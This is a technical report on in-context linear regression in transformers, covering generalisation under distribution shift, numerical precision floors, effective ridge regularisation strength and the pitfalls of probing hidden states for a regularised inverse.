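In the diversity experiments, the networks' agreement with ridge regression depends on the Gaussian rules used in training. Raventós and colleagues also drew rules from a Laplace distribution, for which the best predictor is not ridge regression. Beyond the threshold, the networks learned the best predictor for that distribution.

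### New directions

A general solver should work on problems unlike those in training. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* and concluded that OLS, gradient descent and similar rules do not explain how the networks generalise.

Hill and colleagues trained 12-layer networks on noise-free prompts with 40 pairs in 20 dimensions. All training inputs came from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace, so the other ten directions never occurred. The networks did well on new inputs from that subspace, but their error was much higher on inputs from the missing directions. OLS handles both cases equally well. When the researchers blended the two kinds of input, the networks' error rose gradually with the share of the missing directions.

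They obtained almost the same result when they restricted the weight vectors instead of the inputs. In that version, however, failure outside the subspace is expected, because if every training w lies in a known 10-dimensional subspace, the best predictor fits ten coefficients and assumes the rest are zero. An exact least-squares solver with this assumption built in would need only 10 pairs instead of 20, and it would fail on any w outside the subspace.

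The networks fit this description. In tests with subspaces of different dimensions, the error levelled off once the number of pairs reached the dimension of the training subspace. One network's implied weights had an average length of 0.35 inside the subspace and 0.04 outside it. Both values are far below 3.1, the typical length of a training rule, so the contrast between them matters more than their size. The experiment rules out plain OLS in 20 dimensions but not least squares in a learned subspace.

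The version with restricted inputs has a different weakness, which is that training does not determine how the first layer encodes directions that never occur. A network could run a perfect solver on its encoded inputs and still fail because the encoding is wrong. Hill and colleagues showed that the network does not simply ignore the missing directions, since its errors differed from those of OLS on inputs projected onto the training subspace. But a wrong encoding would also produce such a difference.

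They also looked at the hidden states just before the output. For prompts from the training distribution, these vary mostly along two directions that are nearly the same from prompt to prompt. In a statistical test based on these directions, 94% of new prompts from the training subspace passed, but only 19% of prompts from the missing directions did. For a network trained on all 20 dimensions, more than 90% of both kinds passed. Unfamiliar directions therefore change the network's final representation as well as its accuracy. The test does not show where in the network the change begins. Also, any network that has to output a single number could end with a low-dimensional state, whatever its algorithm.

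### New scales

Tests that change only the scale of a problem don't introduce unfamiliar directions. Hill and colleagues multiplied all the inputs in a prompt by a factor between 0.5 and 10. The errors of OLS and ridge regression stayed almost flat, but the error of a network trained at a single scale grew rapidly as the factor moved away from 1. Training on inputs at scales 1, 2 and 3 greatly reduced this increase.

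This result rules out an exact formula, but not gradient descent with fixed step sizes, which also diverges when the inputs are too large. With 40 pairs in 20 dimensions and a step size suited to the typical eigenvalues, doubling the size of the inputs makes it diverge, because each step then multiplies the error in the steepest direction by about −6.8 instead of −0.94.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, likewise found that linear attention is not robust to changes in the input distribution. This is expected, because the layer uses the same matrix Γ for every prompt. Larger transformers were more robust, especially when trained on prompts from varied input distributions.

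Transformers' performance depends on the training range even in problems with one input variable. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) trained transformers on functions of the form ax + b. The models performed well on test data from the training distribution, but none learned this form robustly, with or without noise. Their errors depended on boundary values, the limits within which nearly all the training values lay. Training on distributions with a larger variance improved generalisation.

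A sharper test is to scale the outputs and leave the inputs unchanged, so that XᵀX and the step sizes that suit it stay the same. The predictions of OLS, ridge regression with a fixed λ, and any fixed number of gradient or Newton steps from zero are all linear in y. Multiplying the outputs by ten therefore multiplies these predictions by exactly ten, and their squared errors on noise-free problems by 100.

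Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, ran this test on a 12-layer transformer. Each problem had 20 noise-free pairs in five dimensions, and they fixed the range of the eigenvalues of XᵀX so that gradient descent with a constant step size would always converge. When they made the true weights, and so the outputs, ten times larger, the network's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, compared with a factor of 100 for the standard methods. Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps retained about the same precision.

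The network's computation is far from linear in the outputs once they leave the training range. Neither fixed step sizes nor a wrongly encoded direction can explain this failure.

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) compared transformers with OLS by altering inputs in the prompt to push the prediction towards a chosen wrong value. If transformers ran OLS, an attack that works on one should work on the other. Attacks designed against OLS had similar effects on some of the transformers, but attacks designed against transformers produced much larger gaps between the two sets of predictions, and these gaps grew as the chosen value moved further from the training distribution. The transformers therefore seem to have weaknesses that OLS lacks, even where their predictions on unaltered prompts agree.

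### The limits of numerical precision

Networks also predict less accurately than OLS on problems from their own training distribution. Hill and colleagues found that OLS had an error several orders of magnitude lower than their networks did once the prompt contained enough pairs to determine the weights. Training for three times as long made no appreciable difference.

Liu and colleagues tested whether more layers would help. An iterative solver becomes more accurate with every step, so a network whose layers carry out such steps should keep improving as it gets deeper. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 20 pairs in five dimensions. At first, the error fell faster with depth than it does for gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had also reported. It then levelled off at a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸ and barely changed between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient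 descent continued to about 10⁻¹⁴, the limit set by rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. A later section compares networks and solvers layer by layer.

The height of this floor depends on the set-up. In an earlier workshop paper, *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues reported a floor of 10⁻⁵. Either level would be negligible on noisy data, where even the best predictor makes much larger errors. The floor matters here because a solver with spare layers should not have one.

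Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to multiplication. They broke gradient descent and Newton's method into three operations: copying numbers between tokens, applying a fixed linear map, and multiplying two numbers that both depend on the prompt. Two-layer transformers learned the copying and the linear map to an error of 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers only reduced the error on multiplication to 10⁻⁶. They also proved that a single-head softmax attention layer cannot square its inputs exactly.

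Training also limits precision. Architectures built entirely from polynomial operations, such as linear attention, can represent gradient descent almost exactly, but standard training left them with an error of about 10⁻⁵, mainly because of random variation between training batches. Limited precision is therefore weak evidence that a transformer isn't running a solver, since even a network with the right structure for one can be imprecise after training.

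Using a training method that reduced this variation, Liu and colleagues taught three-layer polynomial models to perform one step of gradient descent. Applying such a model repeatedly brought the error down to about 10⁻¹³, and its performance fell about 10,000 times less than the transformer's on unfamiliar outputs. But the models learned from examples of the individual steps, and Liu and colleagues did not get a network to discover the whole procedure from regression problems alone.

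### A general solver or a local approximation?

These results could mean that the network runs a general solver imprecisely, or that it has learned an approximation that is valid only near its training data.

The networks handle weight vectors that were not in their training data, match the minimum-norm solution on short prompts, and need only moderately more training rules as the dimension grows. These results support the claim that the networks run a solver, because a lookup of similar training problems would not produce them. But the test prompts all resembled the training prompts, and on such prompts a good approximation to the best predictor would produce the same results.

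The test with scaled outputs gives the best evidence for a local approximation, because a solver that made the same relative error at every scale would have passed it. In several experiments, training on more varied data improved performance at unfamiliar scales, as expected if networks learn to cover a range of values.

Both readings could be true, because a network could follow a solver's steps using arithmetic that is accurate only in a limited range. For example, the GeLU trick for multiplying small numbers gives 0.0099 for the product of 0.1 and 0.1, an error of about 1%, but 0.069 for the product of 1 and 0.1, an error of about 30%. A solver built from such multiplications would be accurate on familiar prompts and fail on larger outputs, even if every layer carried out a recognisable step. Scaling each prompt into the training range and scaling the prediction back would largely fix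 this.

Two papers look for an explicit formula in the simplest case, regression with one input variable, where the inverse is division by a single number. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a linear-attention transformer that approximates the least-squares formula. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction for masked linear attention, where tokens attend only backwards, and reports a numerical example in which a trained network uses that construction.

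Unlike the networks above, that network had the least-squares estimate itself as its training target and was trained with an ℓ₁ penalty, which pushes unneeded weights to zero. The example shows that training can find an analytic solution under these favourable conditions. It does not carry over to softmax transformers in 8 or 20 dimensions, where the network would have to invert a matrix.

The shift tests rule out that those larger networks implement the ridge formula at every scale. The networks could still use a solver that works within the training range, but predictions from inside that range fit a solver and a local approximation equally well. Testing whether the networks compute a solver's intermediate quantities there requires examining their hidden states.

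## What sets the regularisation strength, and can it be measured?

The regularised inverse is a different matrix for every λ, so a researcher needs to know which λ to use before looking for it in a network's hidden states. On the simplest tasks, the noise in the training data determines the best λ, and well-trained networks make predictions consistent with that value. But networks with too few layers make ridge-like predictions even on data without noise, and on some tasks no single λ describes the best predictor.

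### What λ does in each direction

The covariance matrix XᵀX has an eigenvalue s for each of its eigenvectors. This eigenvalue is large if the inputs in the prompt vary a lot along that eigenvector. Ridge regression treats the eigenvectors separately. Along each one, it keeps the fraction

s/(s + λ)

of the OLS solution. In the two-point example, the eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38. With λ = 1, ridge regression keeps 72% of the OLS weights (1, 2) along the first eigenvector and 28% along the second, which gives (1, 1).

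The prompt gives the least information about w in directions with small eigenvalues. Noise of variance σ² in the outputs adds an error of variance σ²/s to the OLS weights along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, so two nearly parallel inputs can make OLS very inaccurate. Zhao describes the shrinkage from a positive λ as a way to control both noise and this collinearity.

A network's effective λ is the λ of the ridge regression whose predictions come closest to the network's. Researchers usually find it by comparing the network with a list of candidates. A finer measurement uses the implied weights. If they contain a fraction f of the OLS solution along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, then the λ for that direction is

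λ = s(1/f − 1).

Ridge regression gives the same value in every direction. A network that shrinks its weights for another reason generally does not.

### Networks follow the noise in their task

For Gaussian tasks, the best λ is σ²/τ², the noise variance divided by the prior variance of each weight. Akyürek and colleagues tested whether transformers use this value by varying both variances in an eight-dimensional problem and comparing the transformer's predictions with those of several regularised linear models. They averaged the squared differences over prompts with too few pairs to determine w.

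The best-fitting λ rose with the noise. For every combination of σ² and τ² tested, the candidate closest to the transformer had the lowest expected error. This rules out a fixed amount of shrinkage built into the architecture. It does not show that the network's λ equals σ²/τ² exactly, because the closest candidate was selected from a list.

The result also leaves open where the network represents λ. All prompts in one setting had the same noise variance and prior variance, so the right λ was constant. A network can store such a λ in its trained weights, for example in the λz term of each Richardson step, without computing it from the prompt.

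### Too few layers also cause shrinkage

In the noise-free experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, the optimal λ was zero, yet networks with two to four layers still matched ridge regression most closely. The researchers chose the best hidden size, number of heads and learning rate separately for each depth, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. Narrow networks showed a similar transition in a 16-dimensional problem.

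An iterative method that starts from zero and stops early leaves the weights too small, so limited computation would explain this shrinkage.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for the smallest networks that were closer to OLS than to ridge regression with λ = 0.1, in seven problems with 1 to 20 dimensions. A single attention head was enough in every case, while the required depth and hidden size rose in steps with the dimension. The two predictors are almost identical on very short prompts. In eight dimensions, the normalised squared difference between them is only about 0.00005 with one example pair and about 0.03 with seven, so the comparison depends mostly on the longer of these prompts.

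In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) give a cleaner example of the effect of depth. They trained networks made only of linear attention layers on prompts with 20 pairs in ten dimensions. Without noise, the loss was 1.77 with one layer, 0.26 with two, 0.012 with three, 0.0002 with four and 2.5 × 10⁻¹² with seven. (These losses appear to be half the squared error, because the formula for a single layer gives 3.55. On that scale, always predicting zero would score 5.) Any shrinkage in the shallow networks therefore came from having too few layers.

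Limited training data may also add regularisation. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) finds that random fluctuations in a finite training set act as an implicit regulariser. An effective λ above σ²/τ² could therefore come from too few layers or too little training data. Repeating the measurement with more layers, and separately with more data, would distinguish the two causes.

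### Early stopping and ridge regression shrink differently

Gradient descent on the plain squared error, started from zero and stopped after k steps of size η, keeps the fraction

1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ

of the OLS solution along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s. At any one eigenvalue, some number of steps and step size will match ridge regression. The match usually fails at other eigenvalues.

For example, seven steps of size 0.094 keep half the solution at s = 1, as does ridge regression with λ = 1. At s = 10, they keep almost all of it, while ridge regression keeps 91%. The table shows the λ that each kept fraction implies. The last column is for seven steps of the same size on the ridge loss with λ = 1, where both noise and limited computation cause shrinkage.

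| Eigenvalue s | Kept by ridge, λ = 1 | Kept by 7 steps on squared error | λ implied by those steps | λ implied by 7 steps on ridge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.46 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Ridge regression would give 1 in every row of the last two columns. Early stopping gives an implied λ that falls as the eigenvalue rises, because gradient descent converges fastest in the directions with large eigenvalues. When ridge regularisation and early stopping are both present, the implied λ reaches the true value only in directions where the iteration has converged.

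For a single linear attention layer, the implied λ falls even more steeply as s grows. The layer multiplies the moment vector by a constant 1/c, so it keeps the fraction s/c, and the implied λ is c − s. For eight noise-free pairs in eight dimensions, the best c is 17, which gives an implied λ of 16 at s = 1 and 7 at s = 10. Above s = 17, the implied λ is negative because the layer overshoots the OLS solution. Fitting one λ to such a network gives an average that depends on the choice of prompts.

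The profile can show that an iterative method stopped early, but not which method it was, because Newton's iteration can follow the same path as gradient descent.

We also can't tell from the shape alone why the network shrinks its weights. It could stop early because it has run out of layers, or because stopping early is a way to deal with noise that takes little computation. Vladymyrov and colleagues noticed the resemblance in one type of network trained on noisy data, where the early layers' predictions suited prompts with high noise and the later layers' suited prompts with lower noise.

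Training more networks would help separate these explanations. If the shrinkage comes from too few layers, it should fade as the network gets deeper, even when the noise stays the same. If it is a response to noise, it should persist in deeper networks and disappear when the network is trained without noise.

### Which prompts reveal λ

A match with OLS on long, noise-free prompts is weak evidence about λ, because a small λ barely changes the solution on such prompts. With 40 Gaussian inputs in eight dimensions, the eigenvalues of XᵀX lie roughly between 12 and 84. In a direction with eigenvalue s = 40, ridge regression keeps a fraction 1, 0.9975 or 0.976 of the OLS solution for λ = 0, 0.1 or 1, respectively. Distinguishing λ = 0 from λ = 0.1 would require measuring that fraction to better than a quarter of a percent.

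The same measurement error matters far less when s is close to λ. If the true λ is 1, an error of 0.01 in the kept fraction changes the estimated λ by about 0.4 at s = 40, but by only 0.04 at s = 1. Very small eigenvalues are also uninformative, because every plausible λ removes nearly all of the solution there. Directions that the prompt does not cover have s = 0 and cannot be used to estimate λ.

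A network's systematic errors can easily look like regularisation. Suppose a network makes all its predictions 10% too small on long prompts, for whatever reason. At s = 40, that shrinkage corresponds to λ = 4.4, even if the network was trained without noise.

Short prompts are more useful for measuring λ. With seven Gaussian inputs in eight dimensions, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue averages about 0.29. At that eigenvalue, λ = 0.1 keeps 74% of the solution and λ = 1 keeps 22%, a difference large enough to detect easily. Networks trained on noisy data are also easier to study because their best λ is larger, so more eigenvalues are near it.

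Selecting prompts with suitable eigenvalues from a large sample of the training distribution is safer than constructing them. A network may respond to an unfamiliar prompt with errors that have nothing to do with its usual λ, as the failures on rescaled inputs in the previous section suggest. The selected prompts should have a range of eigenvalues around the expected λ, because prompts with equal eigenvalues cannot distinguish early stopping from ridge regression.

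### When the noise varies between prompts

If each prompt has its own noise level, no constant λ works well for all of them, and a good predictor has to estimate each prompt's noise from its pairs. Bai and colleagues tested transformers on prompts with one of two noise levels. Vladymyrov and colleagues extended the problem to a continuous range.

They drew the noise standard deviation σ for each prompt uniformly between 0 and a maximum, which they set as high as 7. The regression weights had variance 1, so the best λ for a prompt with known noise was σ², which ranged from 0 to 49 in the hardest setting. They trained linear transformers with one to seven layers for 200,000 steps and tested them on 100,000 new prompts.

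The researchers compared the networks with three versions of exact ridge regression. The first used the same tuned λ for every prompt. The second set λ to a noise estimate from the prompt, the sum of squared OLS residuals divided by n − d. The third was a tuned version that also rescaled and capped this estimate. With 20 pairs in ten dimensions, the estimate's standard deviation is about 45% of the true noise variance, which is why rescaling and capping help.

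The table gives the loss of each method minus the loss of ridge regression with the true σ². The networks have seven layers unless otherwise noted.

| Method | σ up to 1 | σ up to 3 | σ up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, one λ for all prompts | 0.009 | 0.161 | 0.530 |
| Ridge, λ estimated from residuals | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.092 |
| Ridge, tuned estimate | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| Restricted network (GD++) | 0.009 | 0.161 | 0.530 |
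| Full network, 3 layers | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.127 |
| Full network | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.057 |

The full network predicted about as well as tuned ridge regression at moderate noise and better at high noise. When the noise level is uncertain, the best possible predictor averages the ridge solutions for all possible noise levels, weighting each by its probability given the prompt, so tuned ridge regression is not optimal here.

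This average is not ridge regression with any single λ. If noise variances of 1 and 9 are equally likely after the network has seen the pairs, the average keeps 30% of the OLS solution at eigenvalue s = 1 and 72% at s = 10. The implied λ therefore rises with the eigenvalue, from 2.3 to 3.9. Early stopping makes it fall, so the direction of the trend can distinguish averaging from early stopping.

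GD++ is a restricted linear transformer whose attention scores depend only on the inputs, so its predictions are linear in the outputs. It therefore cannot compute the squared residuals needed to estimate the noise. At best, it can perform ridge regression with λ equal to the average noise variance, which is about 16 when σ goes up to 7. GD++ had the same loss as the constant-λ baseline in all three columns, and extra layers could not reduce that loss.

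Vladymyrov and colleagues identified two ways the full network can use its ability to multiply outputs by each other. First, it can rescale every output by a factor that falls as the sum of squared outputs grows. This rescaling is nearly sufficient for long prompts with evenly spread inputs, because ridge regression is then close to OLS multiplied by n/(n + σ²). With n = 20 pairs, the right factor is 0.95 for σ = 1 and 0.44 for σ = 5. Second, the network can reduce the effective step size when the residuals are large, which resembles early stopping.

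Two layers can provably solve the problem exactly when there are only two possible noise levels, in the limit of infinitely many pairs with suitably scaled inputs. The first layer takes a gradient step and the second rescales the result. The required factor in that limit is 1/(1 + σ²). The second layer can only produce a factor that varies linearly with σ², and a straight line can match the required curve at no more than two noise levels.

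A straight line can match the curve at any two points, but not everywhere. For noise variances of 1 and 9, the line is 0.55 − 0.05σ². It gives the correct factors of 0.5 and 0.1 at those variances, but 0.35 instead of 0.2 at a variance of 4. At a variance of 25, it gives −0.7, which reverses the sign of the prediction. A network of this kind would look like perfectly adaptive ridge regression if tested only at the training noise levels. Vladymyrov and colleagues found a related weakness in deeper networks. When trained on σ = 1 and σ = 3, the full networks were more accurate at those levels than networks restricted to diagonal weight matrices, but less accurate at noise levels absent from training.

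Varying noise also changes how to interpret a scaling test. A network that estimates noise should not multiply its predictions by ten when the outputs become ten times larger, because large outputs are evidence of high noise. This does not explain the failure that Liu and colleagues found, described in the previous section, because their problems had no noise.

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) relates the benefit of extra layers in noisy regression to the distribution of the task weights. Its analysis takes the number of pairs to infinity and increases the noise in proportion, so that some uncertainty about the weights remains. In that limit, a single layer of linear attention is enough if the weights are Gaussian with equal variances and the noise level is fixed. Extra layers can improve the final prediction only if the task has more structure for the network to use.

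### When the regulariser is a matrix

A single λ assumes that the weights vary equally in every direction. If their prior is a Gaussian with mean w₀ and covariance matrix S, the best predictor instead minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + σ²(w − w₀)ᵀS⁻¹(w − w₀).

The matrix σ²S⁻¹ replaces λI. It shrinks the weights strongly in directions where they rarely vary, and pulls them towards w₀ instead of zero.

Suppose that, in the two-point example, the noise variance is 1 and the two weights have prior variances of 1 and 1/4. The regulariser is then a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, and the best weights are about (1.21, 0.36). No λ in ordinary ridge regression gives these weights, because their components along the eigenvectors of XᵀX are 64% and −28% of the OLS solution's components, and ordinary ridge regression never produces a negative fraction. A researcher who fitted a single λ to this predictor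 would still get a value, so it is important to check how good the fit is.

Lu and Yu (2025), in *Transformer learns the cross-task prior and regularization for in-context learning*, studied an extreme case. Each prompt had 50 pairs in 100 dimensions, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. The weight vectors w came from a shared subspace with as few as two dimensions. Their linear transformer, which also used layer normalisation, had to output w itself.

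They compared it with ridge regression, tuning λ separately for each prompt by generalised cross-validation, which estimates the held-out prediction error for each λ from the prompt alone. A two-stage version estimated the prior mean and covariance from the training prompts, then used them in the regulariser. An oracle version had the true prior and noise level.

The transformer had a much lower error than tuned ridge regression and beat the two-stage method. As the number of training prompts rose from 2,500 to 20,000, its error approached the oracle's.

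The advantage over ordinary ridge regression comes from learning the two-dimensional subspace, not from a better choice of λ. Ridge weights are always a combination of the inputs in the prompt. On average, 50 random inputs in 100 dimensions capture only half of the squared length of w, and no λ can recover the rest. A predictor that has learned the subspace has 50 equations for two unknowns. When Lu and Yu raised the dimension of the subspace to 50, even the oracle did badly.

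They attribute the learned prior to training on many related prompts. But their training loss only measured how well the estimated weights reproduced the outputs already in the prompt. The minimum-norm solution reproduces those outputs exactly without any information about the subspace, so the loss alone did not require the network to learn the prior. The shared subspace was probably useful because the network had limited capacity.

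They also showed that the mean and covariance of the transformer's estimates, after a correction for noise, match those of the prior. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any method that estimates w accurately will produce estimates with nearly the same mean and covariance as w, wherever it stores information about the prior.

Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, looked at attention scores instead. In least squares, the prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt. If the task weights lie in a subspace spanned by the columns of a matrix W, the weight on the i-th output is

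(Wᵀx)ᵀ(WᵀXᵀXW)⁻¹(Wᵀxᵢ).

This is OLS on inputs projected onto the subspace. Shen and colleagues found that the attention scores in the last layer of trained transformers correlate strongly with these weights.

That result supports a learned subspace, but it is weaker evidence for the inverse. For long prompts with evenly spread inputs, WᵀXᵀXW is close to a multiple of the identity, so the simpler product (Wᵀx)ᵀ(Wᵀxᵢ), which has no inverse, correlates with the attention scores almost as well. Short prompts for which WᵀXᵀXW has very unequal eigenvalues would distinguish the formula with the inverse from the one without it.

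*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) extends the idea to nonlinear tasks. In its account, training stores the tasks' shared structure in the network's weights, and the network uses the pairs in the prompt only to locate the new task within that structure. Such a network needs fewer pairs, but much of its regularisation is fixed before it receives a prompt.

For other priors, even replacing λ with a matrix does not make ridge regression give the best estimate. Suppose each weight is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise variance is 1, and the inputs are orthogonal with s = 1. If the OLS estimate of a weight is v, the best estimate is tanh(v), while ridge regression gives v/2. The best estimate is 92% of v at v = 0.5 and 33% at v = 3, so the λ that ridge regression would need to match it rises from 0.08 to 2, even though the inputs are the same.

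*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) trained transformers on weights of this kind and on sparse and low-rank weights, and reports that they solved all of these problems it tested. It also compared a transformer trained on weights of 1 and −1 with one trained on weights that repeat a sequence of ten integers, each −2, −1, 1 or 2. The second transformer did better on prompts from its own training distribution but worse on prompts with ordinary dense weights.

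## How is a probe for a regularised inverse built, and what can mislead it?

A probe is a regression from hidden states to a quantity in the ridge formula. It is easy to fit, but its score is harder to interpret because, on common test problems, a probe can explain about 90% of the target's variance even if the network never computes an inverse.

### The procedure

A researcher starts by choosing a λ and a target, which can be the moment vector, the ridge weights, the entries of the regularised inverse or the preconditioned query. The target limits which tokens are worth probing, since all of these except the preconditioned query can be computed before the query appears.

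Each new example changes the target, so each prompt length needs its own probe. The diagonal entries of the inverse shrink roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of examples. A single probe for all lengths could therefore score well on these entries just by detecting the token's position, so von Oswald and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for every layer and time step.

Akyürek and colleagues also used separate probes for each layer and prompt length, but their probes learned which tokens to use. Each probe learns one weight per token position, averages the hidden states with those weights, and passes the average to a linear layer or a small neural network. The weights show which tokens the probe relies on. However, the averaging can itself compute a quantity that the network never computed. If each token stored only its own product xᵢyᵢ, an equal average over the tokens would be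 proportional to the moment vector, even though the network had never added up the products. Probing one token at a time avoids this problem.

Training and test data have to be split by prompt, because tokens from the same prompt share the same inputs and weights. Each prompt also needs new inputs. If all prompts share the same example inputs, the regularised inverse is a constant matrix, and a linear probe on the raw query predicts the preconditioned query perfectly.

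The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the probe's mean squared error divided by the target's variance. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the mean. The normalised error is 1 − R². Both are unreliable on short prompts with a small λ, because a few nearly singular covariance matrices dominate the average. With Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and λ = 0, the preconditioned query has infinite variance unless t is at least d + 4.

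What a high probe score shows also depends on how the researcher computes the target. Von Oswald and colleagues used a six-step Chebyshev approximation of the preconditioned query. In the earlier case of 40 pairs in 20 dimensions, six well-tuned steps can still leave 25% of the error in some directions. A high score on such a target is evidence for the approximation, and supports the exact inverse only on prompts where the two nearly agree.

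### Linear probes and small neural networks

A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. The next attention layer computes its queries, keys and values in much the same way, so a target that a linear probe can decode is in a form that the next layer could use.

A small neural network can also multiply and divide, so its success supports a weaker conclusion. In the two-point example, the preconditioned query (0.2, 0.4) equals (1, 2) divided by 5, the determinant of XᵀX + I. Suppose a layer stores the vector (1, 2) and the number 5 separately. A linear probe would fail across prompts because the divisor varies, but a small neural network could learn to divide. Its success would then show only that the transformer had done the inversion up to the final division.

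Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. A large probe that received the hidden states of all tokens could therefore run ridge regression itself.

Hewitt and Liang measured this risk with probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's hidden states. They compared accuracy on the real task with accuracy on a control task, in which every word has a randomly chosen tag that the probe can only memorise. They call the difference selectivity. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised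 selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

Linear probes are better suited than complex ones to testing whether the network has put the information needed for the regularised inverse into a usable form. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. But the prompt already contains everything needed to calculate the inverse, so that estimate would not show whether the network has made the information usable.

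A linear probe can fail even when the target is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered syntactic structure in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes. If a small neural network used as the probe also fails, the target may still be spread over several tokens, as in one version of Newton's iteration, or the probe may have had too few training prompts. A failure is stronger evidence that the target is absent if the same probe succeeds on a transformer whose weights the researcher has set by hand to compute the target.

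### The raw query is already a good guess

With 100 Gaussian examples in ten dimensions, the eigenvalues of XᵀX lie roughly between 47 and 173. The inverse is then fairly close to a multiple of the identity, so the preconditioned query looks much like a rescaled copy of the query. The size of this effect follows from a short calculation original to this report.

Let the t inputs and the query x be independent standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and set λ = 0. The target is (XᵀX)⁻¹x. No direction is special, so the best linear guess from x alone is a multiple cx. Its mean squared error per coordinate is

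m₂ − 2c·m₁ + c²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of 1/s and 1/s² over the eigenvalues s of XᵀX. The error is smallest at c = m₁, where it equals m₂ − m₁². The target's variance is m₂, so

R² = m₁²/m₂.

For Gaussian inputs, standard results on inverse Wishart matrices give

m₁ = 1/(t − d − 1) and m₂ = (t − 1)/((t − d)(t − d − 1)(t − d − 3)).

Substituting them gives

R² = (t − d)(t − d − 3)/((t − 1)(t − d − 1)) ≈ 1 − d/t.

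With d = 10 and t = 100, R² is 0.889. A probe that receives nothing but the query therefore scores almost 0.9.

A single attention step raises the score further. Linear attention can compute XᵀXx in one layer, as in Richardson iteration. A linear probe that combines x with this vector explains about 1 − (d/t)² of the variance, or 0.986 in the same example. A score of 0.98 in a network's second layer would therefore be evidence of little more than one multiplication by the covariance matrix.

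The other targets have similar, simpler stand-ins. The table shows the R² that a linear probe reaches from each stand-in alone, using the same kind of calculation with λ = 0 and noiseless outputs.

| Target | Simpler quantity | 100 examples, 10 dimensions | 40 examples, 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned query | The query x | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Preconditioned query | x and XᵀXx | 0.99 | 0.70 |
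| Off-diagonal entry of the inverse | The same entry of XᵀX | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| OLS weights | The moment vector | 0.90 | 0.66 |

A probe's score therefore needs to be compared with the same probe's score on the network's input layer. A useful summary is the share of the remaining variance that a later layer explains. If the input layer scores 0.89 and a later layer scores 0.95, the later layer explains 55% of the variance that the raw query leaves unexplained.

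### Harder prompts

Shorter prompts weaken the confound. With 20 examples in ten dimensions, the raw query explains only 41% of the variance. Ill-conditioned inputs, which vary much more in some directions than in others, also help, but only if those directions change from prompt to prompt.

If all prompts share one input covariance C, the probe can learn C⁻¹ as a fixed matrix. The score from the raw query then stays at exactly 0.889 for 100 examples in ten dimensions, however ill-conditioned C is. If each prompt has its own randomly rotated C, and the query comes from the same distribution as the examples, the score is 0.889 divided by

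(average of c) × (average of 1/c),

where the averages are over the eigenvalues c of C. For ten eigenvalues spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100, the divisor is 6.2 and the score falls to 0.14. Adding XᵀXx raises it only to roughly a third.

The eigenvalues should take many different values. If they take only two, some linear combination of x and XᵀXx matches the regularised inverse at both, so one attention step would be enough to compute it on long prompts.

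The network must also have trained on prompts of this kind. Otherwise a low score may only reflect the failures on unfamiliar inputs described earlier.

### Why probes are poor at identifying λ

On long prompts, changing λ does little more than rescale the target. If XᵀX is 100 times the identity, the preconditioned query is x/100 at λ = 0 and x/101 at λ = 1. A linear probe fits the scale of its target, so it predicts both targets equally well from the same hidden state.

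The same happens on realistic prompts. With 100 Gaussian examples in ten dimensions, a linear probe trained to predict the λ = 10 version of the preconditioned query would reach an R² of about 0.999 from a layer that contains exactly the λ = 0 version. In 20 dimensions, the squared correlation between the targets for λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 is about 0.997 with 40 examples, but only about 0.7 with 20. These figures use formulas for large dimensions. As with predictions, prompts are informative when some of their eigenvalues are close to the candidate values of λ.

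The remedy is to fit probes for a range of λ on such prompts and look for the value with the best score. Uncorrected scores favour large λ, because a larger λ brings the regularised inverse closer to a multiple of the identity and so makes the target easier to predict. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the score from the raw query alone rises from about 0.5 at λ = 0 to 0.7 at λ = 10. Each score should therefore be compared with the input-layer score for the same λ.

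A linear probe can also mislead when a layer stores several steps of an iterative method, such as x, XᵀXx and (XᵀX)²x, because the probe can combine them to approximate the target for many different λ. The best score may then reflect which λ is easiest to approximate.

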